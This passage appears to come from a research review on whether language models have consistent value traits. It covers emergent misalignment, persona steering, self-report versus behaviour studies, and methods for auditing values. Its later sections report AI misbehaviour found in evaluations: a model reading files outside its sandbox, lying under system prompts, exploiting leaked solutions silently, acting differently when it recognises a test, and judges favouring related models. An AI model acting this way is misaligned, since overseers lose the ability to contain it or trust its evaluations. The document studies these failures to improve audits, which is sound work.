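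The control with requested code suggests that the model learns something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-14B. Before any harmful training, the model read identical replies after a prompt describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and Nadaf extracted a few directions from the difference in the model's activations. Because the replies were identical, their topic and vocabulary could not explain the difference.

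Removing these directions from the activations throughout narrow fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Random directions had no such effect in either test. This is strong evidence that the directions cause misaligned answers in this model, but removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. In the model's written answers, Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast between intentions. Versions trained on insecure code for education gave misaligned answers slightly more often than those trained on unexplained insecure code.

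In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) likewise produced or largely reversed misalignment in four open-weight models by steering single features linked to personas. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that explanations of this kind rely on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's activations. It instead examines how similar the training data is to what the base model already represents.

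*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic, offers one explanation for these results. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code also makes other malicious behaviour more likely. Writing the same code for a security class is not a sign of malice, so training on it should not have this effect.

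This would explain why traits move together even when no one trained them together, and it predicts that the traits that do so will be roughly those that occur together in characters. The support from Hunter and colleagues is modest. Known correlations between human traits predicted the side effects of fine-tuning at only 0.32, and the persona selection model doesn't explain why the effects of different training methods spread differently. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

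Emergent misalignment is a very broad change, closer to a shift from a good character to a bad one than to a change in honesty or fairness. Even after this change, most of GPT-4o's answers stayed acceptable, and Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when a question's format resembled the training data. General dispositions and specific cues both seem to affect the answers.

### Why retraining may reveal dimensions that default models lack

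Retraining a model can give stronger evidence that two values share a cause than a correlation across models can. If honesty and care are correlated across 50 models, this may be because some companies train carefully for both. If a researcher retrains one model for honesty and its care changes too, the company, the original training data and the model's size cannot explain the change, because they stayed the same. But if the retraining examples teach both honesty and care, the result does not show that one leads to the other.

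Even a perfect intervention shows only that a change in some quantity would alter many answers. It does not show that existing models differ in that quantity. Suppose a single quantity affects all honesty items equally, and each item also varies between respondents for reasons of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between any two items is then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + 0.25}$$

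where σ*f* is the standard deviation of the quantity across respondents. In a set of retrained variants, some pushed towards honesty and others away from it, σ*f* might be 1, which gives a correlation of 0.80. If developers have trained all their released models to be about equally honest, σ*f* might be 0.1, and the correlation falls to 0.04. The same mechanism exists in both groups, but only the retrained variants differ along it.

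*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the general traits two open-weight models both showed by default were all desirable, while all ten undesirable traits appeared only under steering. Steering along a direction can therefore produce an undesirable trait in both models even if that trait doesn't distinguish them in ordinary use.

Factors from retrained variants are thus most useful to developers who want to know what else might change when they fine-tune a model. Scoring a few dozen released models on the 19 traits that Hunter and colleagues analysed would show whether the same three factors also distinguish those models. The difference between base and instruction-tuned models is the most likely to appear among both retrained variants and released models, because retraining moved Qwen3.5-9B along it and it may also account for much of the single desirable trait that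 Zierahn and colleagues found across 244 models.

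## Whether measured dimensions predict behaviour

Most people who assess a language model cannot retrain it, but they may have its answers to a questionnaire and want to predict how it will treat users. Researchers had already found that Big Five scores predict models' behaviour poorly. This could be because models' descriptions of themselves are uninformative, or because the Big Five are the wrong traits to ask about. Contreras tested the second explanation by writing a questionnaire about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers.

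### A questionnaire written for language models

Twenty-five models from 17 developers each answered the 300-item questionnaire 30 times. Most items are statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The ratings produced the five replicating factors discussed earlier: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (keeping to instructions and withholding judgment), guardedness (caution and refusals), boldness (original and opinionated answers) and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help). These factors are closer to personality traits than to values, although guardedness and deference matter for safety. Every factor had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

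Contreras observed behaviour by sending each model 20 everyday requests, four for each factor, and collecting five replies to each, for a total of 2,500. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on all five factors. Three language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rated the full set, except that none rated models from its own developer. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

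| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

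Self-reports correlated with people's ratings at an average of 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People and automated judges agreed much better, at 0.51. Outside raters can therefore detect differences in how the models behave, but the models' self-reports mostly don't reflect those differences. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's self-report placed it about two standard deviations below the average model in guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average.

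The high alphas don't rule this out, because they would be just as high if each model had learned a consistent but inaccurate description of itself. Alpha measures only internal consistency, so evidence from behaviour is needed to establish predictive validity, the extent to which a score predicts something outside the questionnaire.

### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Noisy ratings can hide a real relationship, so Contreras also estimated what the correlations would be without the noise. If each score is a true value plus random error, the errors add to the variance of both measures but not, on average, to their covariance. The observed correlation is then smaller than the true one:

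$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Here *r*ₓₓ and *r*ᵧᵧ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the share of each one's variance that is not error. To estimate the reliability of the human ratings, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves, correlated the two sets of averages across models, and adjusted for the smaller number of ratings in each half. The questionnaire's reliability came from comparing the first 15 runs with the last 15.

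For guardedness, the reliabilities were 0.62 and 0.975, so even a perfect relationship would produce an observed correlation of about 0.78. Dividing the observed correlation of −0.14 by this maximum gives −0.18, which is still close to zero, so noise in the ratings does not explain why self-reported guardedness did not predict behaviour. For verbosity, the maximum was 0.56, and the same correction raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.71.

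The evidence that verbosity is an exception is weaker than it looks. The 95% interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing these limits by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25, which includes every positive correlation and extends past the maximum of 1. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Analysing each request separately gave some further support, as self-reported verbosity correlated positively with people's ratings on 13 of the 20 requests. But it hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12). If the exception is real, it probably concerns unrequested additions more than length.

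The correction deals only with random error, so it cannot help if the 20 requests gave models little occasion to show a trait. When Contreras used only the four requests written for each factor, the correlation for guardedness rose to 0.35 and the one for responsiveness fell to −0.42. These correlations are based on only six to nine ratings per model, and the responsiveness ratings in this subset had a reliability of about zero, so the results mainly show that the study needed more requests. For deference, the problem was instead that every model averaged below 2 on the five-point scale, which left few differences between models from which to predict anything.

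Scoring mistakes can matter as much as noise. An earlier version of the study did not reverse the items with negative loadings before averaging. The faulty guardedness score correlated at −0.42 with the correct one. It also correlated positively with behaviour, but that correlation disappeared once Contreras fixed the mistake.

### Automated judges and shared assumptions

On responsiveness, self-reports correlated much more strongly with the automated judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). A researcher using only the judges would probably have concluded that this part of the questionnaire works. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but Contreras ran this test on one factor of five without correcting for multiple tests.

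Contreras also asked whether all three measures could reflect a single quality. If they did, the correlation between self-report and people would have to be at least the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation was 0.18, but with 25 models, the uncertainty is large enough that a single quality remains possible.

The correlation between the judges' ratings and the self-reports rose to 0.67 after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these do not explain the agreement. Models from different developers may have learned a similar idea of how a helpful assistant sounds, which could affect both how they describe themselves and how they judge others. Using several judges would not remove such a bias, because they could all share it. For example, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared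 with 0.44 for people's ratings, so the judges were measuring little besides length.

A judge with a narrower task has less room for such assumptions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used a judge only to identify which of two actions a reply recommended. Its decisions matched the researchers' own in all 100 replies they checked.

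### Personality traits, advice and laboratory tasks

Taubenfeld and colleagues studied four personality traits, rather than values, in 25 models: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They took 155 statements from human questionnaires and reworded them as general advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes became a recommendation to do so. Gemini 3 then turned each statement into 16 requests for advice, each with one action that fits the statement and one that opposes it. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. After human checks, 2,262 requests remained.

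The comparison with self-reports used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of human annotators agreed, to exclude those with an obvious right answer. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to choosing an action half the time. An ordinary person might well choose the impulsive action in about half of these scenarios, which were selected because people disagree about them. The models' ranking on each trait is better evidence, and there too, self-ratings often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait. Within some models, stronger agreement with a statement even went with less support for it in the scenarios based on that statement. Taubenfeld and colleagues present these relationships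 in graphs without correlation coefficients, so it is hard to compare their strength with Contreras's results.

The models' advice was nevertheless very repeatable. Even when annotators were evenly split, a model recommended the same action in more than 91% of its replies on average. Single replies from ten different models also agreed more than 83% of the time, which leaves few differences between models for a questionnaire to predict. Item-specific responses would produce this combination of repeatable choices and uninformative trait scores, but so would differences in impulsiveness that the models' self-ratings failed to measure. Some of the apparent firmness also came from the prompt, which required models to choose one action. Without that requirement, most of them tended to say that both were possible.

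In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) looked for links between self-report and behaviour within each model. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry penalties. A sycophancy test checks whether the model changes its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagrees. The researchers ran each model 27 times per task, with repeated runs across different system prompts and temperatures.

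About 24% of the relationships between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Among individual models, only Qwen3 235B did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its relationships in the human direction.

If self-report and behaviour were unrelated, only about 5% of the relationships should have been significant by chance. The results suggest that some links exist but do not follow the human pattern, although the comparison with 5% is inexact because the repeated runs are not fully independent. The test is also a weak one of whether models have traits, because one model's runs differ only in their settings. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues found that instruction tuning makes most self-reported traits more stable, which leaves even less variation to relate to behaviour.

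### Values, prejudice and real requests

Evidence about values is scarcer. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models with one questionnaire on moral values and two on prejudice. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures concern for care, fairness, one's own group, authority and purity, and the other two measure sexist and racist attitudes. The researchers paired each questionnaire with a task close to ordinary use:

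| Questionnaire | Task |
|---|---|
| Moral foundations | Advice on realistic dilemmas, scored by GPT-4o |
| Sexism | Reference letters for male and female job candidates |
| Racism | Neighbourhood recommendations for Black and white users moving to large US cities |

The models' scores on different questionnaires correlated much as people's do. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), and those that valued fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). But the scores' correlations with behaviour were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in the letters and housing advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but often described female candidates as warm and generous.

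Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women may trigger responses learned in safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. Model size could also produce a negative correlation between bias on the questionnaire and bias in advice. Within a model family, larger models tended to give less racist answers on the questionnaire but more biased housing advice, so size may affect both without either affecting the other.

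The negative correlations are less certain than the absence of strong positive ones. One model could not follow the task instructions, which left 16. Two unrelated rankings of 16 models will correlate beyond ±0.5 about one time in 20. The correlations between questionnaires come from a similarly small sample. Each construct was also tested with only one task, and a model could well write biased letters without showing the same bias elsewhere.

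In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open-weight models two questionnaires on Schwartz's ten values and two on the Big Five personality traits. They measured behaviour with 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums. Each query had five prepared responses, and they calculated the probability that the model would write each one.

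These responses were linked to values using data from an earlier study, in which 681 participants rated how closely the responses resembled their own thinking and completed short questionnaires on values and personality. A response counted towards benevolence, for example, if its ratings were correlated with participants' benevolence scores. Song and colleagues then compared which values and traits each model ranked highest by each method.

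| | Schwartz's values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the two questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Rank correlation of response probabilities with the longer questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Rank correlation of response probabilities with the shorter questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Variance in questionnaire answers explained by the value or trait (expected by chance) | 53% (23%) | 49% (9%) |
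| Variance in response probabilities explained by the value or trait (expected by chance) | 4% (4%) | 2% (3%) |

The last two rows bear on whether models have value dimensions. A model gave similar answers to questionnaire items about the same value, but was no more likely to give similar probabilities to two responses expressing the same value than to two random ones. The wording of the items probably explains part of this difference, because models can usually tell what a questionnaire item measures. When Song and colleagues asked models to identify the values expressed in the realistic responses, the average F1 score was only 0.10.

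The scoring method may also have hidden some structure. The published formula averages the log-probabilities of complete responses, and every additional word lowers a response's probability, so differences in length could outweigh differences in values. The rule for selecting responses ignores the sign of the correlation. If the researchers applied it as written, some responses expressing the opposite of benevolence would have raised the benevolence score. Adjusting for length, comparing only responses to the same query and reversing the scores of opposed responses would make any such structure easier to detect.

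### When self-reports do predict behaviour

The most favourable evidence comes from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, which shares several authors with *The Personality Illusion*. It notes that broad traits predict specific actions poorly in people too, with correlations that seldom exceed 0.20, while questions about what someone intends to do in a particular situation reach about 0.47. The study therefore compared Big Five questions with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that specific intentions guide actions. A Big Five question might be whether the model is cautious, while an intention question is whether it intends to turn cards over carefully in "this card game".

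The study tested 11 models on four tasks, which covered risk, sycophancy, honesty about confidence in factual answers, and implicit bias. The researchers varied whether the questions were specific or broad, whether the questionnaire was in the same conversation as the task, and whether variation within each model came from settings, such as temperature and system prompt, or from written personas. The table shows results for specific questions and varied settings. Its last column compares each model's behaviour under the same settings with and without the questionnaire in the conversation.

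| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Answers to specific questions asked in the same conversation had an average correlation of 0.40 with honesty, sycophancy and risk, about as strong as the link between intentions and behaviour in people. The best Big Five correlations on these tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. Of all 88 Big Five correlations in this part of the study, three were statistically significant, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Much of the earlier failure may therefore have come from asking overly general questions.

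But agreement within a conversation has a simpler explanation than a stable disposition. A language model generates each reply from all the text before it, including its own answers. If it has just written that it intends to resist social pressure, resisting is a natural way to continue. The questionnaire also described a policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models tended to adopt whichever one they had been asked to evaluate. The description could therefore change both the answers and the behaviour, even without an instruction to be consistent.

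The sycophancy results support this explanation, because the questionnaire changed the behaviour it was meant to predict. Models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in both kinds of conversation (correlation 0.59), but their behaviour was not. For Qwen 235B, the settings that produced more sycophancy with the questionnaire in view tended to produce less without it (correlation −0.96).

Honesty provides the best evidence that questionnaire answers and task behaviour are linked even when they come from separate conversations, though the researchers call this evidence provisional. The questionnaire and the task still shared a temperature, a random seed and a system prompt, so a system prompt that made the model more careful could have affected both. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation when the conversations were separate.

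On implicit bias, a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes was correlated with more stereotyping. The researchers consider this consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress bias sometimes show the same pattern. Still, anyone who relied on the model's stated intention would wrongly expect less stereotyping. When the researchers include this task without reversing its sign, the average correlation in the same conversation falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

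These results don't contradict Contreras's, which concern whether self-reports show which models are more guarded or verbose. The factorial study tested whether self-reports track changes in one model's behaviour across settings. The success of specific questions is also weak evidence for a broad value dimension. A question about turning cards over can predict that behaviour without predicting risk-taking in medical or financial advice. The MASK finding on lying, discussed at the start, has the same limitation.

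### Personas change self-descriptions more than choices

Giving a model a persona could in principle make its character more stable and its self-reports closer to its behaviour. In the factorial study, 30 personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But where a model's self-reports had failed to predict its behaviour in separate conversations, they still failed with personas, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. *The Personality Illusion* similarly found that telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness scores but had almost no effect on sycophancy.

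Song and colleagues used demographic personas, such as an elderly or right-wing person, and compared the resulting changes in values with human differences in the European Social Survey. On the 40-item values questionnaire, the changes tended to match the direction of the human differences for all eight personas but were about three times too large. The changes in response probabilities had no overall relationship to the human differences, with an average similarity of −0.03. Researchers who validate simulated respondents only with questionnaires could miss this mismatch.

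Personas sometimes change behaviour. Contreras notes that Serapio-García and colleagues found the expected shifts in text that models wrote after persona prompts. Writing style may be easier to change than choices in a card game or a moral dilemma.

### Looking for dimensions in behaviour itself

A questionnaire can miss a dimension that is clear in behaviour. Suppose four models admit their mistakes in 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of tasks, and refuse to falsify figures in 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The two behaviours are perfectly correlated across the models, so one quantity could account for both. But if all four models rate themselves 5 out of 5 for honesty, the questionnaire won't show any difference between them.

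Finding a dimension of behaviour that spans tasks requires a factor analysis of models' actions in different tasks, not of their self-reports. Contreras's factors describe self-reports, so their failure to predict behaviour doesn't show how behaviour is organised. The closest example among released models is Stewart and colleagues' analysis of refusals by 81 models. Separate tendencies to refuse different types of request explained the models' behaviour better than a single tendency to refuse. Hunter and colleagues found broad factors in ratings of behaviour, but in model variants they had retrained to differ.

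The advice scenarios from Taubenfeld and colleagues would suit a test of whether empathy is a dimension of ordinary models' advice. A researcher could score each model on half of the empathy scenarios and use that score to predict its choices in the other half, which should be based on different questionnaire statements. Empathy would be a dimension of the models' advice, regardless of what they report about themselves, if the score predicted those choices better than both the model's assertiveness score and the average choice of all models. Because the 25 models usually recommend the same action, the test would first need scenarios on which they disagree.

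## How to audit a model's values without assuming dimensions

A value audit assesses which values a model acts on, to support a claim about its deployment. The model will encounter far more situations than anyone can test, so the auditor has to infer how it will behave in the untested ones. Suppose an insurer wants a model to answer customers' questions, and an auditor has tested its honesty in 200 conversations about home insurance. If honesty is a dimension of the model's behaviour, those results also help predict how honestly it will handle car insurance, complaints and cancelled policies. If its responses are item-specific, the results support claims only about conversations much like those tested, and the auditor has to test the other topics separately.

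Assuming that a model's values follow a dimension greatly reduces the work of an audit, but if the assumption is wrong, the audit may be wrong about everything outside the sample. The auditor doesn't have to assume either way, because suitable data can test whether the dimension exists.

### Current practice

Developers publish the largest assessments, mostly in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic ran about 4,100 audit sessions using about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. In each session, an AI investigator simulated a situation and could hold dozens of conversations with the model. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, scored the transcript for several dozen behaviours, such as fraud, flattery and self-preservation. It scored nearly every transcript for every behaviour, so a conversation about personal finance also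 received a score for harmful sexual content. The averages therefore depend heavily on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models.

One of these averages is for "misaligned behavior" in general. Anthropic could calculate this average even if a model that helps with fraud in one scenario were no more likely to deceive a user in another, so it is not evidence of a dimension.

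The card's honesty results show why this matters. In coding tasks where someone had left the solution in the files, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Claude Opus 5 to use it without telling the user. But on MASK, a benchmark for lying, Mythos 5.1 contradicted its own beliefs more often than Opus 5 did. It was more likely to follow system prompts to make false claims it considered harmless, such as that the Moon landing was faked. Which model is more honest depends on the test, and a combined honesty score would hide this.

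OpenAI also publishes an overall score for how well its models follow the Model Spec, the document that sets out how they should behave (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The test has 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the document. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. Overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. With only two or three conversations per part, the test provides little evidence about any particular rule. Guo and Wolfe warn that the percentages do not reflect how important or common each situation is, and recommend comparing models on each section of the document instead.

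OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test closer to real use. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are easier to interpret than an average over invented scenarios, but they cover coding work at OpenAI, not advice to customers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also simulated ChatGPT conversations.

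Outside evaluators have a smaller role in these system cards, but they sometimes find what a developer misses. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself, but an outside partner discovered that the model was reading files outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Anthropic acknowledges that its own evaluations had missed this. Findings like this describe particular incidents rather than score the model on a value.

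Regulators ask mainly about severe risks. Anthropic's framework for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how the company assesses and reduces such risks. The EU code treats misalignment with human values as one possible source of risk, but does not require a values questionnaire or a passing score.

A developer can also argue for safety without relying on an average. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about pervasive misalignment and misalignment that depends on context. It argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It argues that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low, but concedes that some of it may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. A value audit also needs to assess the two separately, because a model can be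 honest in general and still mislead people in one kind of situation.

### Choosing the claim and the situations

An auditor should begin with a claim that test results could refute. For the insurer, one such claim would be "In English-language chats about home insurance, under our current system prompt, the assistant mentions any exclusion that affects the customer's claim in at least 98% of relevant conversations." This specifies the setting, the behaviour and an acceptable failure rate, whereas "The model is honest" is too vague to test.

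The test should cover the whole product, not just the main model. Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, passes some requests to other models when its safety filters trigger. Anthropic found that this combination behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the other models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

For the insurer, the best source of test situations is a random sample of real customer questions, with personal details removed. To help find failures, the auditor should add difficult cases, such as a customer who is about to buy a policy that will not cover them. These results should be reported separately, because the estimate of how often failures occur comes from the random sample. OpenAI similarly warns that error rates on its difficult conversations do not represent ordinary use.

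Audits also need realistic material, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic examined internal activity in Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, and found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports this figure and objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether the effect makes the model's behaviour look better or worse. An auditor could investigate this by giving the model the same situation with and without obvious signs of a test.

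If the claim concerns a broad value, the auditor also needs evidence that each item relates to that value. Human ratings can provide this evidence. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) collected them for the realistic queries and responses that Song and colleagues later used. On average, 46 people rated how similar each of the 520 responses was to their own thoughts. A response counted towards a value only if these ratings correlated at 0.3 or higher with the raters' own scores on that value.

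The researchers chose this method because reading a text to judge its values worked poorly. When they had people rate samples from two existing datasets this way, the results matched the original value labels for only 5% of items in one and 10% in the other.

Their own labels also need checking. Testing 520 items against ten values gives 5,200 correlations. With 46 participants, about 220 of these (4%) would reach 0.3 in either direction by chance if responses were unrelated to the values. The study found 549, so up to about two in five could be accidental. An auditor could remove many of the accidental ones by testing the selected items on new participants.

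The items may also fail to separate related values. When Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to prioritise benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11 points, while its security score rose by 1.08. They attribute this to GPT-4o's poor understanding of benevolence, but the labels could equally be the cause.

Value Portrait uses realistic questions, but its scores are self-reports, since each model rates how similar a response is to its "own thoughts". Self-reports often fail to predict behaviour, so an auditor should instead have the model answer the questions in its own words and have raters judge the answers.

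### Varying the format and rating the replies

Han and colleagues used six prompts for every item, three of them with the answer options in reverse order. They also subtracted each model's average rating from its scores, as researchers do with Schwartz's questionnaire.

QSTN, the questionnaire software mentioned earlier, automates more of these variations. It can reverse the options, remove "don't know", add or remove a middle option, introduce spelling mistakes and paraphrase the question. The table shows some results from *QSTN* on the share of answers that were fully robust to each change.

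| Model | Options reversed | "Don't know" removed | Question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 76% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 81% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 73% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 39% | 16% |

Mistral 7B was more robust than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B when the options were reversed, but less robust when the question was paraphrased. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model that is robust to one variation is robust to others.

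QSTN also lets researchers ask each question in a new conversation, ask them one after another in the same conversation, or put them all in one message. Its developers recommend a single message for simulating survey respondents with long personas. For Llama 3.3 70B, this took less than half as long as separate conversations and matched the answers of human subgroups about 8% better. A single message is a poor choice for testing whether a value dimension exists, because earlier answers can influence later ones. Separate conversations take longer but avoid this problem.

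Free-text replies have no scale, but the scenarios still need something like balanced keying. If the honest action in every scenario is to add a warning, a model that adds warnings to everything will look honest. In some scenarios, the honest action should be to leave out a warning that has no basis. Similarly, the right action should sometimes be to help and sometimes to refuse.

An AI judge can rate thousands of replies, but its question should be narrow, such as "Did the reply mention the flood exclusion?" The judge that Taubenfeld and colleagues used made no mistakes in 100 checks, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. Guo and Wolfe tested their grading rubrics on invented replies that people had already labelled as compliant or not. Invented replies are useful when failures are rare, since a random sample of real replies may contain none.

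The judge's errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations contain a serious failure, and the judge finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 110 conversations, only 10 of which contain a serious failure. People should therefore read every flagged conversation, and a random sample of the rest to look for failures the judge missed. Judges may also favour related models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour about 0.1 points more leniently on a ten-point scale when told that Claude was responsible. The bias is small but could matter when two versions of a model have similar scores.

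The auditor should withhold some items from the developer, or the model may learn to pass the test without behaving better elsewhere. In OpenAI's tests of resistance to jailbreaks, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data. A value audit could likewise reserve scenarios from writers who did not contribute to the training examples. The auditor should repeat the audit after any fine-tuning, because Hunter and colleagues found that training for one trait can change others. If the model improves on the old items but not on the reserved ones, it has probably just learned to pass the test.

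### A test of whether the answers generalise

The key question is whether a model's answers to some items help predict its answers to others, and how similar those items have to be. Answering it requires a comparison group of perhaps 40 models from several developers, and items grouped into families, where each family covers one situation. The items in this example use a five-point scale with balanced keying, but the method also works for ratings of behaviour.

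1. Give every item to every model under several prompts, and average each model's answers to each item.
2. Hold out one developer's models and a fifth of the items. Use the other models to calculate the average answer to every item.
3. Use the other models' answers to the remaining items to estimate a few latent scores, which are positions on factors. Then estimate how strongly each held-out item depends on those scores, again using only the other models.
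4. Estimate each held-out model's response bias and latent scores from its answers to the remaining items.
5. Predict its answers to the held-out items by the four methods below, and calculate the average squared error of each.
6. Repeat until every developer and every item has had a turn, then repeat the whole procedure while holding out complete families of items.

The four predictions for model *i* and item *j* are:

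$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{(a)}\quad & \mu_j \\
\text{(b)}\quad & \mu_j + b_i \\
\text{(c)}\quad & \mu_j + b_i + \textstyle\sum_k \lambda_{jk}\theta_{ik} \\
\text{(d)}\quad & \mu_j + b_i + s_{ij}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here μ is the average answer to the item, *b* is the model's response bias, θ is a latent score and λ is the item's loading on it. The term *s* is the average amount by which the model's answers to, say, the five remaining items most similar to item *j* differ from method (b)'s predictions, with the sign reversed for items keyed in the opposite direction. The auditor should judge similarity by the items' content, before seeing any answers.

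For example, suppose the average answer to an item is 3.8 and the model tends to answer 0.4 points too high. Item averages predict 3.8, and adding response bias gives 4.2. If the model has a latent score of −1 and the item has a loading of 0.9, method (c) subtracts 0.9 from 4.2 and predicts 3.3. If the model's answers to similar items were 0.2 points higher than expected, method (d) adds 0.2 to 4.2 and predicts 4.4. The model actually answers 3, so the squared errors are 0.64, 1.44, 0.09 and 1.96. The latent score gives the best prediction here, but the methods should be compared by their average squared error over many models and items.

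The next table shows invented average errors for separate sets of items on honesty, loyalty and fairness. For each set, random variation between runs would leave an error of 0.30 even with perfect knowledge of the models.

| Prediction from | Honesty | Loyalty | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Item averages | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| (b) Item averages and response bias | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| (c) The same, plus latent scores | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
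| (d) The same as (b), plus answers to similar items | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

For honesty, latent scores reduce the error from 0.70 to 0.45. No method could reduce it by more than 0.40, so latent scores account for 0.25/0.40, or about 63%, of the predictable differences that response bias does not explain. This supports the existence of an honesty dimension. Similar items predict almost as well, as expected, because they depend on the same dimension. If the error of method (c) rises only to 0.47 when the auditor holds out whole families, the dimension extends to new situations.

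The loyalty items do not support a dimension. Latent scores make the predictions slightly worse because the analysis has fitted noise. The models still differ in ways that repeat from run to run, which is why the error is well above 0.30, but their other answers do not predict those differences. The auditor therefore has to test each loyalty item that matters.

Fairness generalises only between similar items. Using answers to similar items reduces prediction error by 0.28 out of a possible 0.40, while using latent scores reduces it by 0.04. If method (d)'s error then rises from 0.42 to 0.68 when the auditor holds out complete families, a model's fairness in hiring scenarios, for example, is weak evidence of its fairness in dividing an inheritance. A claim about fair treatment in hiring could still be well supported.

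Small differences between methods may be due to chance. The auditor can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of developers and item families, with replacement, and recalculating the errors. Sampling individual models would make the results look too certain, because models from one developer are often closely related.

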